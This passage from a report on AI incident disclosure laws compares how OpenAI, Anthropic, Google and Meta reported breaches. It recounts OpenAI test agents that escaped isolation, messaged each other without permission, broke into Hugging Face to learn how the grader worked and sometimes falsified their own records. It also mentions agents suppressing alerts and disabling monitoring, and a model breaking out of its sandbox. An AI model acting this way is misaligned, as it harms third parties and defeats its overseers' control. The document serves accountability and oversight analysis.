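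New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Individuals cannot sue under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that if someone else has modified a developer's model, the developer may explain in its report how little it knows about the incident. This will matter for models that people can download and change.

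Federal law could still displace both state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. New York's new office is allowed to accept federal rules as an alternative way to report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would exclude anything that happened during structured testing.

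### The break-in at Hugging Face

That exclusion matters because the best-documented AI incident of 2026 happened during a test. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found flaws in a service that supplied them with software, used that service to message each other and reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

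| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Early sign | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | First alert | Staff traced unusual network activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Second alert | Staff found that agents had taken over the software service and shut it down; tests resumed on July 7 |
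| July 11–13 | Event | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | First publication | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | Detection | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | Notice | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | Second publication | OpenAI announced its involvement |
| August 26 | Full accounts | OpenAI and METR published separate reports |

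Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data, before it knew of its own role. The report dates this contact to July 17, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them because of the break-in, which helped the companies realize that they were investigating the same event.

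OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed several chances to understand sooner from signs its own staff had seen. It told the public two days after the July 19 alert, 10 days after the break-in began and 24 days after the first alert. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the importance of what one team saw in May was not apparent to the leaders handling the July 5 alert.

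Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published within five days of the start of the break-in, reports unauthorized access to some internal data and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. The company was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and said it would contact any affected customers directly. OpenAI's later report adds that its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private collections of code and downloaded a private file from a user's account. Neither report gives the total number of people affected.

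### How OpenAI's explanation changed

In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) attributed the incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the second model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI dated these additions and put them on the same page as the original notice, so readers can see what changed.

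The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. OpenAI originally said the agents wanted the answers to the test. By August, both OpenAI and outside investigators had found that many agents already had the right answers but wrongly believed a grader would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grading worked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

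OpenAI attributes the behavior to four causes: cheating to earn a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This explanation is more useful than "the model went rogue" because other developers can check their own tests for impossible tasks and shared services.

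### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and received about 1,300 records of individual agents. They found that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

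METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that the risk of a harsh report discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

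The biggest limit of METR's study is that it covered what the agents did, but not OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The public therefore has fairly independent evidence about why the agents attacked, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of why two alerts failed to stop them.

METR has since called for deeper investigations in which investigators can run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went further, asking for the kind of access that US transport safety investigators get after a crash, required by law if companies refuse. OpenAI deserves credit for letting METR in and for giving it more data when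 it asked, but a company that can choose the questions can also leave out the ones it would find most embarrassing.

### Whether the law required a report

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the agents were in a safety test. That is probably right, but being in a safety test is not enough for an exemption. The law's exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of those it evaluated. A regulator would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

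The same event can be an incident under one reporting system and not under another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) included the Hugging Face breach in its public list of AI incidents because it directly harmed a company's property, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). The EU code sets a five-day reporting deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is less clear how the code applies to a prototype that was never for sale.

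California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

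OpenAI responded that it had been open about the problem and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The state's partial reliance on OpenAI's publications supports its claim of openness. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure seems closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than the Hugging Face case, because the agents were in use rather than being tested. If OpenAI reported it to the state, the report would be confidential.

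### The Hacktron researchers

In the second OpenAI case, Hacktron researchers broke in during late July and gained access to OpenAI's private code. People outside the two companies learned of it in September, at least a month later.

| Stage | Hugging Face case | Hacktron case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | Late July |
| Detection | By Hugging Face, then by OpenAI on July 19 | By the researchers who found the flaws |
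| Notice | July 20 | Date unclear |
| Publication | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September |

A delay of a month or more is normal for a privately reported flaw. But a full account would also include when OpenAI learned of the access, when it closed the route, and whether it found evidence in its records of anyone else using it. Customers would particularly want to know whether OpenAI's monitoring detected the researchers before they identified themselves, because a company that can detect researchers has a better chance of detecting criminals.

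### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts and notified the affected organizations. The day after publishing the report, it corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

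Google's case had little to do with AI. In June 2025, criminals who trick employees over the phone got into a Google database of business contacts. Google announced this on August 5 in an update to its earlier warning about the same group. On August 8, it said it had finished notifying those affected. It described the stolen information as basic and largely public.

Meta's case is the closest to what people worry about with personal agents. In December 2024 an outside researcher told Meta that people could read strangers' conversations with its AI assistant because the servers did not check who was requesting them. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025, paid the researcher $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse. The public learned of the flaw that July from the news site TechCrunch.

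| Incident | Time to publication | Named cause | People affected | Outside investigation | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10 days from the break-in | Agents cheating on a test | No total published | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood | Yes, on the model's status |
| Hacktron's access to OpenAI | At least a month | Flaws in forum software and sign-in | Unclear | Outsiders found the flaws | Unclear |
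| Attackers' use of Claude | About two months from detection | Attackers deceived the model | About 30 organizations targeted | None announced | Yes, on speed |
| Theft from Google | One to two months | Phone scam | Business contacts; no total published | None announced | An update, but no correction |
| Meta's exposed conversations | Over six months from the report | Missing permission check | No known abuse | An outsider found the flaw | None known |

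OpenAI announced the Mixpanel breach quickly, a day after receiving the affected records. It also did well on speed and outside investigation in the Hugging Face case, but Hugging Face had already published when OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret. Meta was under less pressure because it knew of no victims. The five events are too different to rank the companies, and a single incident would be a poor basis for a ranking.

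### What investigators can find out

Governments can demand documents that companies do not publish. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly sought records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and lead to changes in its models.

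An agency that asks several companies the same questions could compare them much more fairly than outsiders can, if it publishes what it learns. State officials have also applied pressure, although not always accurately. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model behind the July attack as one that OpenAI had "released", but it was an internal prototype.

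Outside evaluators such as METR cannot compel companies to disclose information, so they depend on what staff are willing to tell them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

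Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company needs rules about confidential material, and evaluators who leaked it would soon lose their access. But even if the firings were justified, employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's unexpected question. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators. A written agreement on what staff may discuss with METR would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer questions.

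### Why an open company can look worse

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Like the count of OpenClaw's flaws, that number depends on how hard people looked and what they counted. After the break-in, OpenAI improved its monitoring tools and used them to search old records.

A company can appear more dangerous than another because it notices and publishes more of its incidents. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, notices 16 and publishes 12, while another has 60, notices 12 and publishes three. Judged by published incidents, the first company appears four times as dangerous, although the second has three times as many incidents.

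KQED reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of models escaping from restricted test environments. In Anthropic's case, a researcher had asked an early version of its Mythos model to break out and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. Google, Meta and xAI may have had no escapes, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them.

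The bias does not excuse everything a company discloses. OpenAI was wrong to let a test continue after the June 27 alert, regardless of how many mistakes its competitors have hidden. But if regulators punish every admission and never look for hidden incidents, companies will learn to search less carefully for incidents of their own.

A fair comparison would need the same details from each company:

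| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Dates of the first warning, the event, detection, containment, notice and publication | A company that counts only from detection looks quick even if it detected the problem late |
| The definition of an incident, including near misses | One company may count an escape that another files as a test result |
| How many agents ran, and how much of their activity the company monitored | Eighty incidents among a thousand agents are worse than 80 among ten million |
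| The number of people affected, and the number for whom the company cannot tell | "No evidence of abuse" may mean that nobody kept the records |
| Who investigated, what they could see and what the company removed | An outside name on a report may cover only part of the story |
| A dated list of corrections | Readers can tell honest revision from quiet rewriting |

Companies that make personal agents should also report how many people use the product and how often it took a harmful action without permission. Regulators would have to check some of the underlying records, because a company that looks less carefully for harmful actions would otherwise report fewer of them.
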